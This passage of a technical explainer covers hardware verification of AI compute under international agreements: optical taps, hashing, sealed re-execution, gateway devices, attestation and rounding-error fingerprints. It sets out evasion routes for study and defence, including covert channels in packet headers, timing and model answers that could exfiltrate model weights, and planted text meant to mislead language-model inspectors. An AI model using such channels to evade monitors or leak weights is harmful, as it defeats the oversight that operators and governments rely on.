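Disks for the samples cost extra. Keeping 0.01% of the traffic at full rate produces about 220 TB a day per unit. At roughly €18 per terabyte, the price implied by the previous section's archive estimate, hard drives for a month of samples would cost about €120,000, or around 1% of the unit's price, and drives for a year of samples about 12%. These are upper bounds because real links don't run at full rate all day, but the verifier would probably still have to check samples promptly and delete them, or keep far fewer.

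For a site with 200,000 GPUs, the storage and compute taps in the table would cost about $47–66 million without new transceivers, while the parts at the edge would cost $885,000. The storage and compute taps would account for 0.5–0.7% of the site's cost, within the 1% that Cankaya considers ideal. He estimates that taps at lower optical levels of the compute fabric would cost up to 1.5%. None of these figures includes installation, guards or inspections.

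### Whether enough parts exist

A global treaty would need taps on millions of links. Cankaya starts from Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 15 million H100s, or 58,600 units. But his parts totals correspond to 390,600 units, which matches Epoch's projection of 100 million H100 equivalents by 2027. The table gives both.

| Part | Needed for 15 million H100 equivalents | Needed for 100 million | Supply figures cited in the note |
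|---|---|---|---|
| Optical switches | 58,600 | 390,600 | about 10,000 in 2023; over 50,000 a year projected by 2029 |
| Single-mode transceivers, if every unit needs them | 37.5 million | 250 million | about 71 million fast transceivers of all kinds projected for 2026 |
| FPGAs | 0.2–0.4 million | 1.6–2.7 million | probably low millions a year |
| Splitters | 19 million | 125 million | about 200 million bought by China Mobile alone over 2025–27 |

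Splitters are plentiful, but optical switches are the tightest constraint, since equipping even today's stock of chips would take more than a year of switch production at the rate projected for 2029. This comparison is rough, because the forecasts cover switches designed for other purposes, and a device that only selects one fibre from many is simpler than one that connects many to many. Counting chips in H100 equivalents also overstates the number of links, because newer chips do more computation per connection.

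Cankaya expects taps at the edge first, storage taps within months or a year, and compute taps over several years unless governments treat the matter as urgent.

### Amodo's tests of the hashing stage

The cost estimates assume that cheap chips can hash traffic as fast as it arrives. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports testing this at 400 Gb/s, using generated traffic rather than traffic from a working AI cluster. A link at that speed carries about 50 GB a second, in up to 595 million packets if every packet is the minimum size.

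Amodo first tried a server with a 32-core processor. With packets of 1,500 bytes, two of the fast hash functions kept up with the traffic, one of them using 48 of the processor's 64 threads. Larger packets, which AI data centres often use, were easier, but none of the functions kept up with the smallest packets. The firm then tried Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. The card's hashing hardware levelled off at about 162 Gb/s because each packet had to cross the card's memory twice.

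A large server on every link would take up too much space and cost too much in a cluster with 10,000 links or more, so Amodo Design concludes that some verification schemes will probably need FPGAs or custom chips. It has not yet tested either. Cankaya claims that hashing at 400 Gb/s would fill less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA, based on published designs for the separate parts.

The choice of hash function may matter as much as the hardware. The fastest functions in Amodo's tests, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key. They aren't designed to stop someone who knows the key from finding different data with the same digest, but the prover needs the key to recompute the digests and check that the tap isn't leaking secrets. BLAKE3, which needs no secret key, was the slowest and reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets.

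With 64-bit digests and the smallest packets, two different packets would share a digest by chance after about nine seconds on average, compared with more than a thousand years for 128-bit digests. But one 128-bit digest per 1,500-byte packet adds up to about 45 TB a day on a busy link, so a practical system would cover many packets with each digest, as a commenter on Amodo's post suggested.

### Copper links

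A copper tap has to read the signal and retransmit it, because an electrical signal can't be split the way a splitter divides light. At the newest speeds, the signal may have lost up to 45 dB by the time it reaches the tap, leaving about one part in 30,000 of its power. Optical taps therefore can't detect work that stays inside a copper-linked rack.

Cankaya considers two ways to tap the traffic. The maker of the rack's switch chips could add an output that copies a sample of it. This would add no delay, but only the manufacturer can do it. The makers of retimers, small chips that clean up a signal partway along a cable, could add a similar output. Each pass through a current retimer adds about 60 nanoseconds of delay, and faster versions will probably add more. He expects either approach to take at least a year to reach manufacturing. With both, the verifier would again have to trust a complex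 chip from a company that may be subject to the prover's government. Baker and colleagues likewise found that the strongest kinds of network tap need redesigned hardware next to the AI chips.

Optical links may eventually displace copper. SemiAnalysis' *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* explains that copper limits a scale-up domain to one or two racks, and that placing optical connections right beside the chips would allow larger domains. The verifier would then have fibres to tap again, but at their lane speeds the copied light would be too weak without amplification.

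### Google's TPU pods

TPU pods use fibre between racks, but Google sends light in both directions through the same fibre at the same wavelength. Separating the two directions requires a component called a circulator, which loses some of the light, and the pod's optical switches use up much of the remaining loss the link can tolerate. Gigamon describes a tap for two-way fibres that carry several wavelengths, but its method can't separate two signals at the same wavelength.

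Google could install transceivers with a separate fibre for each direction, but the pod would then need twice as many optical switches. Cankaya suggests that faster transceivers could offset the increase by carrying the same traffic over fewer links. Without separate fibres, a verifier would have to rely on taps around the pod.

### Encrypted links

Encryption makes a captured array unreadable, but a tap can still work because in most systems the operator holds the keys and can store them until the verifier asks for a sample. According to Cankaya, most of the computation for frontier AI still runs on unencrypted internal networks, and Google's TPUs and AMD's accelerators don't encrypt the links between chips.

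The difficult case is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that hides its data and keys even from the machine's owner. Nvidia plans to extend this protection across its processors and the links between them. If the keys exist only inside the chip and disappear after each session, the operator can't hand them over later.

The simplest solution is to leave the tapped links unencrypted. Customers would then lose protection against a dishonest operator, which is the reason for using such an environment. Cankaya argues that taps at the edge could replace some of that protection by recording any attempt to take customers' data out of the building. They would not stop the operator from reading the data inside. An active tap could instead decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic as it passes, but this would add delay and require a device that handles everyone's secrets. The verifier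 could also run its checks inside the protected area, but it would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

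## From recorded traffic to a verdict: commitments, random challenges and re-execution

A tap copies traffic that the verifier isn't allowed to read, so Cankaya's system overview proposes recording the evidence and examining it in separate steps. Simple devices hash all the traffic as it passes. Later, more complicated computers inside a sealed facility examine a random sample of it. Speed matters less at this stage because no customer is waiting.

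### One request, from the wire to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request enters a monitored block of servers over a tapped link, and the answer leaves over the same link, a token or so at a time. The tap handles both, without identifying them, as part of one stream of bytes that also contains administrators' sessions, model files and other customers' conversations. Cankaya wants the tap's circuits to be impossible to reprogram and to read only enough of each packet to find where the content begins, which would make the tap hard to attack through content it never interprets.

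The tap computes one hash over the contents of a group of packets and sends the verifier only that hash. The prover and the verifier each record when the hash arrives. The tap doesn't attach a timestamp, because the last digits of a precise timestamp could carry a hidden message.

A splitter gives the prover a copy of every hash. The prover also has a copy of the traffic, so it can recompute each hash and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It then stores the data and adds an entry to its manifest, which records the declared workload that each piece of traffic belongs to. Because the prover controls the building, it might try to stop an inconvenient hash from reaching the verifier. Cankaya suggests having the taps sign a running digest of all the hashes so far, which would reveal that one was missing.

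The prover could save disk space by regenerating an old answer on demand, but the same text might not produce the same hashes, because operating systems divide data into packets slightly differently each time. Cankaya says that custom networking software can remove this variation and that research demonstrating it will appear soon. Until then, storing the traffic is safer.

Weeks later, the verifier happens to pick a hash that covers part of the contract summary. The check then has six steps:

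1. The verifier sends the chosen hash into the sealed facility over a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the data behind the hash, the matching manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the computation, such as the software version and batch size.
3. Each side's computers reassemble the request and the answer from the packets, and compare them with the hash and the manifest.
4. They run the declared model on the request and compare the result with the recorded answer.
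5. They screen the job against the agreement's rules, for example by looking up the model on a list of approved ones.
6. They compare verdicts and release a result only if they agree.

If there is no problem, the released message contains only the challenged hash. Otherwise, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. Either way, the verifier learns nothing about the contract.

Step 5 is the hardest to automate. Checking whether a model is on the approved list is simple, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone plan a fraud takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using language models as inspectors, but an operator could plant text in its records to mislead them. However, the verifier can re-examine old records with better software for as long as the prover has to keep them, so a cheat would have to fool future screening programs too.

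### Matching hashes to requests

The prover has to know which requests each hash covers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an example in which each packet carries one token and each hash covers 150 packets. If two answers, of 120 and 70 tokens, leave one after the other, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the other 40. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the prover has to produce both prompts, both answers and the point where the hash cuts off the second answer. On a busy link, packets from many conversations would be mixed, and the manifest would also have to preserve their order.

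The two sides have to agree on how many packets each hash covers. If every packet had its own hash, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce 6.3 × 10¹⁵ hashes a year, taking up 200 petabytes. A single hash for a whole month of traffic would need almost no storage, but the verifier would have to repeat a month of work to check it. Hashing packets in groups of 150 cuts the storage to about 1.3 petabytes a year, or around €24,000 of hard drives at the price used earlier, and keeps each check small.

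Very small groups also put the prover's secrets at risk, because anyone who can guess the data behind a hash can confirm the guess by hashing it. If each hash covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash every token in the model's vocabulary in advance, typically about 200,000, and look up the answer. The paper estimates that a single chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try every sequence of three tokens in a month, or every sequence of six if only 1,000 tokens were plausible at each position. It therefore recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together. Groups of 100 or more packets remove the problem.

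As with the labels on sampled links, the verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because re-execution should expose a false entry. The verifier also draws its challenges from the hashes, not from the manifest's entries, so it is as likely to challenge traffic that the prover would rather not explain as any other traffic. Cankaya suggests that the prover could publish a second, vaguer manifest that lists only which hashes belong to, say, a chatbot answer or a file download. The verifier could then aim its challenges at the kinds of traffic it worries about most.

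### The sealed facility

The verifier needs a reliable verdict on data that it must never see. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters of computers inside the prover's data centre. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. The clusters' hardware and software should come from different suppliers, so that one flaw doesn't affect all of them. Splitters feed the same inputs to every cluster and let both the prover and the verifier see everything that leaves.

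This facility needs stricter security than the rest of the building because the verifier's own programmable machines handle the prover's model weights and customer data. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter. But the facility might occupy only three racks, which guards can watch much more closely than a hall full of GPUs.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement away from the data centre. The verifier supplies and operates the computers in an inner room. The prover controls an outer room, where it blocks radio signals and checks that nobody carries data out. A few shared sites would be easier to guard than one at every data centre, but the prover would have to send its secrets there. Cankaya leans towards keeping even encrypted data on site but leaves the choice open.

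Re-running a large model also requires powerful AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to vet fully. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer gives the AI chip the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip can't copy that answer and has to do the computation. The small computer then compares the chip's result with the claimed answer. A prover might still try to hide the claimed answer in the inputs, where its own sabotaged chip could find it. Repeating the job on the other parties' chips as well is a good idea for this reason.

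Nuclear inspectors have used the same idea. The CIVET system analysed radiation readings from warheads with jointly developed software on simple hardware, and showed inspectors only a pass or a fail. Cankaya cites another precedent, TrustGuard, which holds back a processor's output until a much simpler device has checked the work. Its prototype checker took 3,543 lines of hardware design code. Both support the principle of releasing nothing until it passes a check. Neither had to run a large language model, so they are weaker evidence that three rival clusters could run one and agree on the result.

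### When a check fails

Cankaya distinguishes three failures:

- **Missing data.** The prover can't produce the data behind a hash, or produces data that doesn't match it.
- **A result that re-execution doesn't reproduce.** The declared computation gives a different answer from the recorded one.
- **Disagreement between the checking computers.** They examine the same evidence and reach different verdicts.

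He treats missing data as an outright failure by the prover. This seems fair, because the prover knows in advance that it has to keep the data and can store several copies. A result that doesn't reproduce is more ambiguous, because the prover may have declared the wrong job, but it may also have recorded the wrong batch size, or a component may have malfunctioned. The verifier also has to decide how close a match must be, which depends on whether the computation is reproducible to the last digit.

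If the checking computers disagree, any of them could be faulty or compromised, so the disagreement is not evidence against the prover. No verdict leaves the facility, and an investigation begins. However, the verifier's machine could deliberately disagree whenever some secret bit is a 1, and the missing verdict would then leak that bit. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on how many disagreements they will tolerate.

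Repeating a failed check can sometimes distinguish cheating from malfunction. If the checking machine made a random error, the second run will probably pass. But if the prover's GPU made the error while serving the customer, the wrong answer is already in the record, and that honest record will fail every time, just as a falsified one would.

The verifier then has to consider how often honest records fail. Suppose earlier tests put that rate at one in 100,000. In 3,000 checks, an honest prover would average 0.03 failures, and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 2,300. Two failures would be strong evidence that something was wrong, although the cause might be a fault that the tests missed. If the rate were instead one in 1,000, an honest prover would average three failures, and one that falsified 0.1% of its records would average six. But an honest prover would have six or more failures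 about 8% of the time, so six would be a poor basis for accusing a government of cheating.

These rates are illustrative, since nobody can know the real rate until the system exists. The calculation still shows how important it is to measure the usual rate of false alarms beforehand, as Cankaya proposes.

### The Secure Gateway Device

All of this depends on the tap, but a tap built by the prover might leave out some traffic, and one built by the verifier might leak secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (ICML 2026) proposes a Secure Gateway Device to solve this problem. It would sit at the data centre's edge, just inside the point where the operator removes the encryption used on the internet.

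Cankaya calls the principle behind the design "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*. Each side installs processors it trusts, and optical splitters let each side check what the other's processors do, so the two sides don't have to agree on a chip that both trust.

The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter copies the processor's output to the prover, which recomputes every hash. This would catch an extra message in the data, but not one hidden in the timing of the signal or in some subtle property of the light. The hashes therefore pass through a second device, controlled by the prover, which converts the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again on a new schedule. Because this device might alter the hashes, another splitter sends a copy of its output back to the verifier's equipment.

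#### Cleaning up headers and timing

The hashes cover only the contents of packets, so a prover could hide messages in the headers. For example, a computer opening a connection chooses a port number, and the other side sends its replies to that port. A prover that chooses port 5000 for a 0 and port 5001 for a 1 sends one hidden bit with each connection. At 1,000 connections a second, this adds up to about 10 MB a day, and using more of the port numbers would carry up to 15 times as much.

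An active warden closes this channel by replacing the port number, and it keeps a table of the original numbers so that replies still reach the right place. It can set unused padding to zero. But other fields have to be unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess a connection's starting number may be able to hijack the connection. Neither side can be allowed to choose those numbers alone, since it could use them to send messages.

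The two sides therefore choose them together with a coin-flip protocol. Each picks a random number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both have received the hashes, they reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the prover picked 0110 and the verifier 1011, the result is 1101. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, and the result is random as long as one of them chose randomly. A party that dislikes the result could refuse to reveal its number, but the other side would notice. The device prepares these numbers in advance so that traffic doesn't have to wait, and uses them in strict order so that both sides can check that the warden used the right ones.

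The device also holds packets briefly (for example, for 10 milliseconds) and releases them on a fixed schedule. A prover could still send a message by varying how many packets it puts in each 10-millisecond window. The paper estimates that this could carry up to 19 bits per window on a 100 Gb/s link, or about 1.9 kilobits a second. The order of packets from different connections could carry much more. The paper proposes giving each connection a fixed number of packets per window and putting the connections in a fixed order. The prover could then signal mainly by opening and closing connections.

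#### The channel inside the answers

The largest remaining channel is the model's answers, which a warden can't rewrite freely. If the verifier has to tolerate small numerical differences when it repeats a computation, the prover can sometimes choose between two words without failing the check. The paper estimates that these choices can carry about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this is 40 Mb a second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days.

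This is a worst case, which assumes that every GPU is busy and the prover controls every answer. Even so, this channel is far larger than the others, such as faked hardware failures, which would carry only about 1 kb a day. Reproducing the answers exactly would close most of it, so the gateway's effectiveness depends on how exactly re-execution can reproduce them.

#### Design and prototype

The paper specifies where the device sits, how it cleans headers, when it computes hashes and how each side checks the other. The team built only a Python simulation, which handled about 39 Mb/s. A single 100 Gb/s link carries about 2,500 times as much.

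The separate parts are further along. The Rice University warden, for example, was designed for 100 Gb/s links, but it assumes that its owner trusts it, and verification has to work without that trust. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, using one inference server, one gateway and one server for checking. Cankaya's overview also raises the unsettled question of what happens when the two sides' processors disagree, because the alarm has to reach people outside the building and a rival state will try to block or misuse it.

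### The dispute over trusted chips

In principle, chips could report their own activity, which would avoid the trouble of setting up splitters, gateways and sealed rooms. The main disagreement about how to build a verification system is whether chips can do this reliably.

#### Chips that report on themselves

Many modern processors support attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement identifying itself and the software it is running. Confidential computing builds on attestation by running an agreed program inside a trusted execution environment and signing the result, so that an outsider can trust the result without seeing the data. Baker and colleagues describe how an AI chip could use these features to issue a certificate for each workload, stating which model, data and code produced the output.

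The best argument for this approach is that it examines the computation directly, while a verifier using a tap has to infer it from network traffic. The chip could also be designed to run only system software that issues certificates, so the prover couldn't avoid a record by keeping a job off the network. A tap at the network's edge can't guarantee that. Parts of the technology already exist. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

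Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, argues that there are also commercial reasons to develop it, because operators could use it to win customers' trust and show regulators that they meet security requirements. He proposes extending today's piecemeal attestations to cover a whole data centre and combining them with tamper-evident cameras and access controls. He says that this still needs research and precise standards, without which no agreement could specify what it requires.

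The main objections concern security. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's products for confidential computing and related functions. A high count can partly reflect a more thorough search, but a verifier would rely on these features. Some flaws in a finished chip cannot be patched, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

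Between rival states, the verifier may also not trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding circuits or changing the layout. Even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change.

#### A small guard beside the AI chip

A compromise is to leave the AI chip untrusted and attach a simpler processor to monitor it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, calls this a guarantee processor. Its design would be open to inspection, and it would sit inside an enclosure that shows or responds to tampering. In the study's stronger designs, the processor is in the path of data entering and leaving the AI chip, possibly in place of the network card.

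This approach can prevent violations as well as detect them. The guarantee processor could block a forbidden job, and the enclosure could permanently disable the AI chip if someone tried to break in. The prover could therefore make credible promises about the future, which a record of past traffic can't support. The parties could also update the rules if enough of them approved.

But both sides would still have to trust the guarantee processor, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. If a manufacturer started in 2026, the change would be complete between about 2030 and 2034. Devices added to existing chips would be ready sooner, but an attacker could detach them more easily.

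#### Designs without a jointly trusted chip

Cankaya wants the field to give much less priority to finding a complex chip that rival states would both trust. He argues that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build jointly trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. With splitters and duplicate processors, each side has to trust only its own electronics. The equipment can also work with AI chips already installed, and the parties can replace a flawed tap without replacing the GPU next to it.

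Even if such a system needs no mutually trusted chips, both sides still have to trust the splitters, walls, guards and inspections. Each side needs processors that its rival hasn't compromised, which are difficult to obtain even for a national security agency. Evidence from outside the chip is also less precise, and Baker and colleagues consider off-chip methods best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation.

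The external approach looks more credible for an agreement between the United States and China in the next few years, because nobody can go back and vet millions of existing chips. Attestation may be enough between a regulator and companies in the same country, and it would be far less intrusive. An agreement could also use both, so that a cheat would have to forge the chip's certificates and produce network traffic to match.

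### Proofs that need no sealed room

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed facility. They let the prover demonstrate mathematically that a hidden model produced a committed answer, while revealing nothing else about the model's weights. But generating them takes a lot of computation. According to Cankaya, the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model over 2,048 tokens. An earlier system, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory, for a model with only 81 million parameters. At zkLLM's speed, one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day, and 100 GPUs about 11,000.

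That may be enough for random checks. If all 11,000 proofs succeed, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the records are false. The 100 GPUs would be 0.05% of a 200,000-GPU site. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation, but this extends zkLLM's results far beyond the model sizes tested. If the computation grew in proportion to model size, each proof would take 100 times as much. These proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, which only approximates the GPU's calculation. Reproducing the GPU's exact rounding inside a proof is still an open problem.

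### How many checks are enough

The 0.028% comes from a short calculation that applies to any kind of random check. Let *p* be the fraction of records that are false. A record drawn at random is honest with probability 1 − *p*. If the verifier makes *n* independent draws, the probability that all of them are honest is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

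Suppose 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,000 at random. The chance that it misses all the false ones is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0497, so the chance of finding at least one is 95.03%. If a small fraction *p* of the records is false, the verifier needs about 3/*p* checks for 95% confidence. The table uses Cankaya's figures for the first two rates and adds a lower one.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.01% are false |
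|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% | 25.9% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 63.2% |

The checks can be spread over time. If 0.1% of records are false, a verifier who checks 100 a day has only a 9.5% chance of finding a false one on any given day, but a 95% chance of finding at least one within 30 days.

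The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a larger cluster needs no more checks to detect the same *fraction* of false records. But the same fraction of a larger cluster is more computation. Cankaya assumes that a site with 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day. If 0.1% of the records were false, they would cover 17 million requests, roughly the work of 200 GPUs. If the prover falsified the records of only 1,000 requests, 3,000 checks would have about a 0.02% chance of finding one, and the verifier would need around 51 million checks for a 95% chance. The parties therefore have to decide how much hidden computation they can tolerate before choosing how many records to check.

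The formula also assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, 3,000 checks have a 78% chance, not 95%, of exposing at least one when 0.1% of records are false. The prover must also be unable to predict which records will be checked.

Another assumption is that all records matter equally, but one may describe a short chat and another a large step in a training run. A prover could therefore put a lot of forbidden work into a few false records. The verifier could choose records with probability proportional to their declared computation. A prover might then understate the computation in the false records, but re-execution should expose this in any that the verifier draws.

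The most important assumption is that the forbidden work left a record. Sampling can find a false entry or traffic that the prover can't explain, but not a job that ran on a model already in memory and sent nothing past a tap, because no hash of that job exists. To rule out such a job, the verifier has to show that the declared work left the hardware too little time to run it, which is the purpose of throughput accounting.

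## How rounding errors identify the computation behind an output

Re-execution is conclusive only if repeating the same computation reproduces the recorded answer exactly. The new answer often differs slightly because a computer rounds the result of almost every addition, and the final error depends on the order of the additions.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

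Addition is associative in exact arithmetic, meaning that (*a* + *b*) + *c* always equals *a* + (*b* + *c*), but rounding can make the two results differ. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in its September 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although their exact total is zero.

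A processor's reduction order is the order in which it adds the terms of a long sum. This order can vary with the chip, program and batch size. The resulting pattern of rounding errors is a numerical fingerprint, which a verifier can use as evidence of how the prover computed an output.

### From one sum to a matrix multiplication

Each number in the product of two matrices is a sum of products, often thousands of them. A GPU divides this work among its cores using a program called a kernel. The kernel usually splits the output matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one core, which computes the whole sum for every number in its tile.

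This works well if there are enough tiles. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, so more than half of an H100's 132 cores would be idle. The software may then switch to a split-K kernel, in which several cores each add up part of a sum and the GPU combines the partial sums. This is faster, but it changes the reduction order.

During decode, each conversation in the batch adds one row to the matrix. The software chooses a kernel based on the matrix's shape, so adding a conversation can change the last digits of the results for all the others.

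Rounding errors also depend on the chip. Tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the multiplication on Nvidia's GPUs, add products in small groups. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that an A100 using bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, adds products to the running total eight at a time. Software can't change this grouping, which differs between generations of chips. Other circuits approximate exponentials and square roots, and their approximations also vary from chip to chip.

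These rounding errors are not random unless a computation uses atomic adds, in which cores add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. Cankaya tested models from Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, and found randomness only in some kernels for models whose weights are stored as integers. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave repeatable results with one kernel but not with another.

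### What fixes the bits

Where there are no atomic adds, Cankaya lists five things that a verifier has to know to reproduce an output exactly:

1. the type of chip
2. the exact weights, in the number format used to run the model
3. the parallel layout, meaning how the operator divides the model among chips
4. the software versions, including any custom kernels
5. the batch size at each forward pass.

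Only the batch size changes while the service is running, and in decode it can differ for each token. The operator can record it as one whole number per pass, which adds almost no overhead. If a pass mixes prefill and decode, the operator also has to record each conversation's stage and length.

In Cankaya's experiments, the number of other conversations in a batch affected a result, but their words never did. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found an exception in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size in PyTorch, a standard AI software library, altered the numbers by only about 0.0000001. But in an 8-bit mode of another software package, the other inputs in the batch altered them by up to 0.03, because this mode chooses its rounding scale from the whole batch. To reproduce such a result, a verifier would also need the other customers'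 inputs.

The list of software versions may also have to include the graphics driver. Yang, Deng and colleagues point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) that the driver sometimes translates a program into machine code when it loads, so a driver update can change the bits even if the program stays the same.

### Testing candidate settings

A verifier first runs the model with the settings the prover declared and compares the resulting bits with the recorded ones. If they match, the check is over. If they don't, or if the prover lost the record of the batch size, the verifier can try other settings until one reproduces the recorded bits. It feeds the recorded words back into the model so that every run processes the same text. It can fill the rest of the batch with dummy conversations.

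The verifier can easily find the batch size of a single decode pass by trying every possibility, which takes at most 256 runs if the batch could have held up to 256 conversations. But an answer of 600 tokens takes about 600 passes, each of which may have had a different batch size, and rounding errors from early passes remain in the key-value cache and affect later ones. If the output bits were recorded for every pass, the verifier can find the batch sizes one pass at a time, in at most 256 × 600 = 153,600 runs. If only the last pass's bits were recorded, it would have to search combinations of batch sizes, and even two possible sizes per pass would give 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations. Searching can therefore fill an occasional gap in the prover's records, but it can't replace the records.

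The verifier also needs a chip that rounds the same way the prover's does. Cankaya compared the effect of a wrong setting with that of switching between an A100 and an H100. The table combines his results with those in *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, which summarizes an earlier round of experiments. A value near 1 means that the effect of the wrong setting can't be distinguished from the differences between the chips.

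| Setting | Visible when the verifier uses the same type of chip | Size of the effect on a different type, relative to the effect of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Format used to compress the weights | Yes | 21–27 |
| Algorithm for attention, which relates each token to earlier ones | Yes | 5–10.5 |
| Batch size in decode | Usually | 1.03 |
| Batch size in prefill | Only for shorter inputs | 1.08 |
| Splitting each layer across several chips | Yes | 0.90 |
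| Giving different layers to different chips | No | not measured |

A verifier with a chip that doesn't match the cluster's can still detect a large change to the software, but can't determine the batch size. Cankaya also tried processing a finished answer in one prefill pass on matching A100s, which is faster than generating it again token by token. This didn't reveal the decode batch size either, so the verifier has to use the slower method.

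The verifier may not trust a chip of the prover's type, so Cankaya would withhold the claimed answer from that chip in the sealed facility. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use by turning noise*, the second part of Cankaya's series, adds a second machine that the verifier does trust. This machine rounds differently, so it can only check that the answer is approximately right.

### Emulating the chip on a processor the verifier trusts

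As an alternative, Cankaya's newer paper presents a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia GPU, so a verifier could predict the exact bits of the output without owning the GPU.

The emulator has three main parts. The first imitates the tensor cores. For an A100, it aligns a group of products by size, drops any bits outside a 26-bit window and adds the rest as integers. The second reproduces the circuits for functions such as exponentials, whose results can differ slightly from the correctly rounded values. Cankaya fed one such circuit every possible 32-bit input and saved the results in a 4 GB table. The third part follows the software's reduction order, using a catalogue of which kernel Nvidia's library chooses for each matrix shape.

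He tested it on Qwen3 4B, mostly one block of the model at a time. For one block on an A100, with an input of 8,000 tokens, he compared about 373 million numbers, and all of them matched. He got the same result on an L40 and an H100. These runs used CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source library, so he could read the reduction order in the code.

Most AI software uses cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed library, which was harder to match. Without the catalogue, up to 71% of the numbers from one multiplication on an L40 differed, typically by one or two units in the last binary digit. With the catalogue, the emulator matched cuBLAS on an A100 and an L40S at all four input lengths that Cankaya reports, from 100 to 4,000 tokens. On an H100, it matched at all but 100 tokens, where 37.9% of the numbers from one multiplication differed because cuBLAS had switched to a kernel whose reduction order he didn't know. A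 pass through all 36 layers also matched on an A100, the only chip for which he reports a full pass.

Yang and colleagues showed that the order in which even a closed library adds numbers can be discovered. They filled a row with zeros except for three numbers: 1,024, −1,024 and one small enough to be lost to rounding when added to 1,024. If the small number is added to a running total that contains 1,024, the final answer is zero. If the two large numbers cancel in a separate part of the sum, the final answer is the small number. They moved the large pair along a sum of 576 terms and found that cuBLAS had divided the sum into three parts of 192 terms.

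They used such tests to build kernels that imitate cuBLAS, and compared the two for 110,813 random matrix shapes on the GB300, a newer Nvidia chip. The results matched exactly, except for 60 shapes where a bug made cuBLAS leave out part of the sum. They also report a complete match on the H100, so the gap in Cankaya's emulator is probably fixable. But their kernels run on the GPU itself, and a program for ordinary processors also has to imitate the chip's arithmetic.

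#### What the emulator would cost

Cankaya didn't measure how much slower the emulator is than a GPU. His cost estimate starts from the usual approximation for inference:

FLOP = 2 × active parameters × tokens.

Checking 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Three large server processors could do this in a day at 60% of their peak speed. Cankaya expects the emulation to multiply this work by at least ten, which would require about 30 processors.

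His pessimistic case has ten times as many conversations, each 100,000 tokens long. He estimates that it would need about 275 processors before the factor of ten for emulation, but this figure seems to assume that they run at full speed. At 60% of full speed, it would need about 460, or 4,600 with the factor of ten. A site with 200,000 GPUs could spare that many, but the factor of ten is a guess, and a slow emulator could require far more.

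#### What it doesn't cover yet

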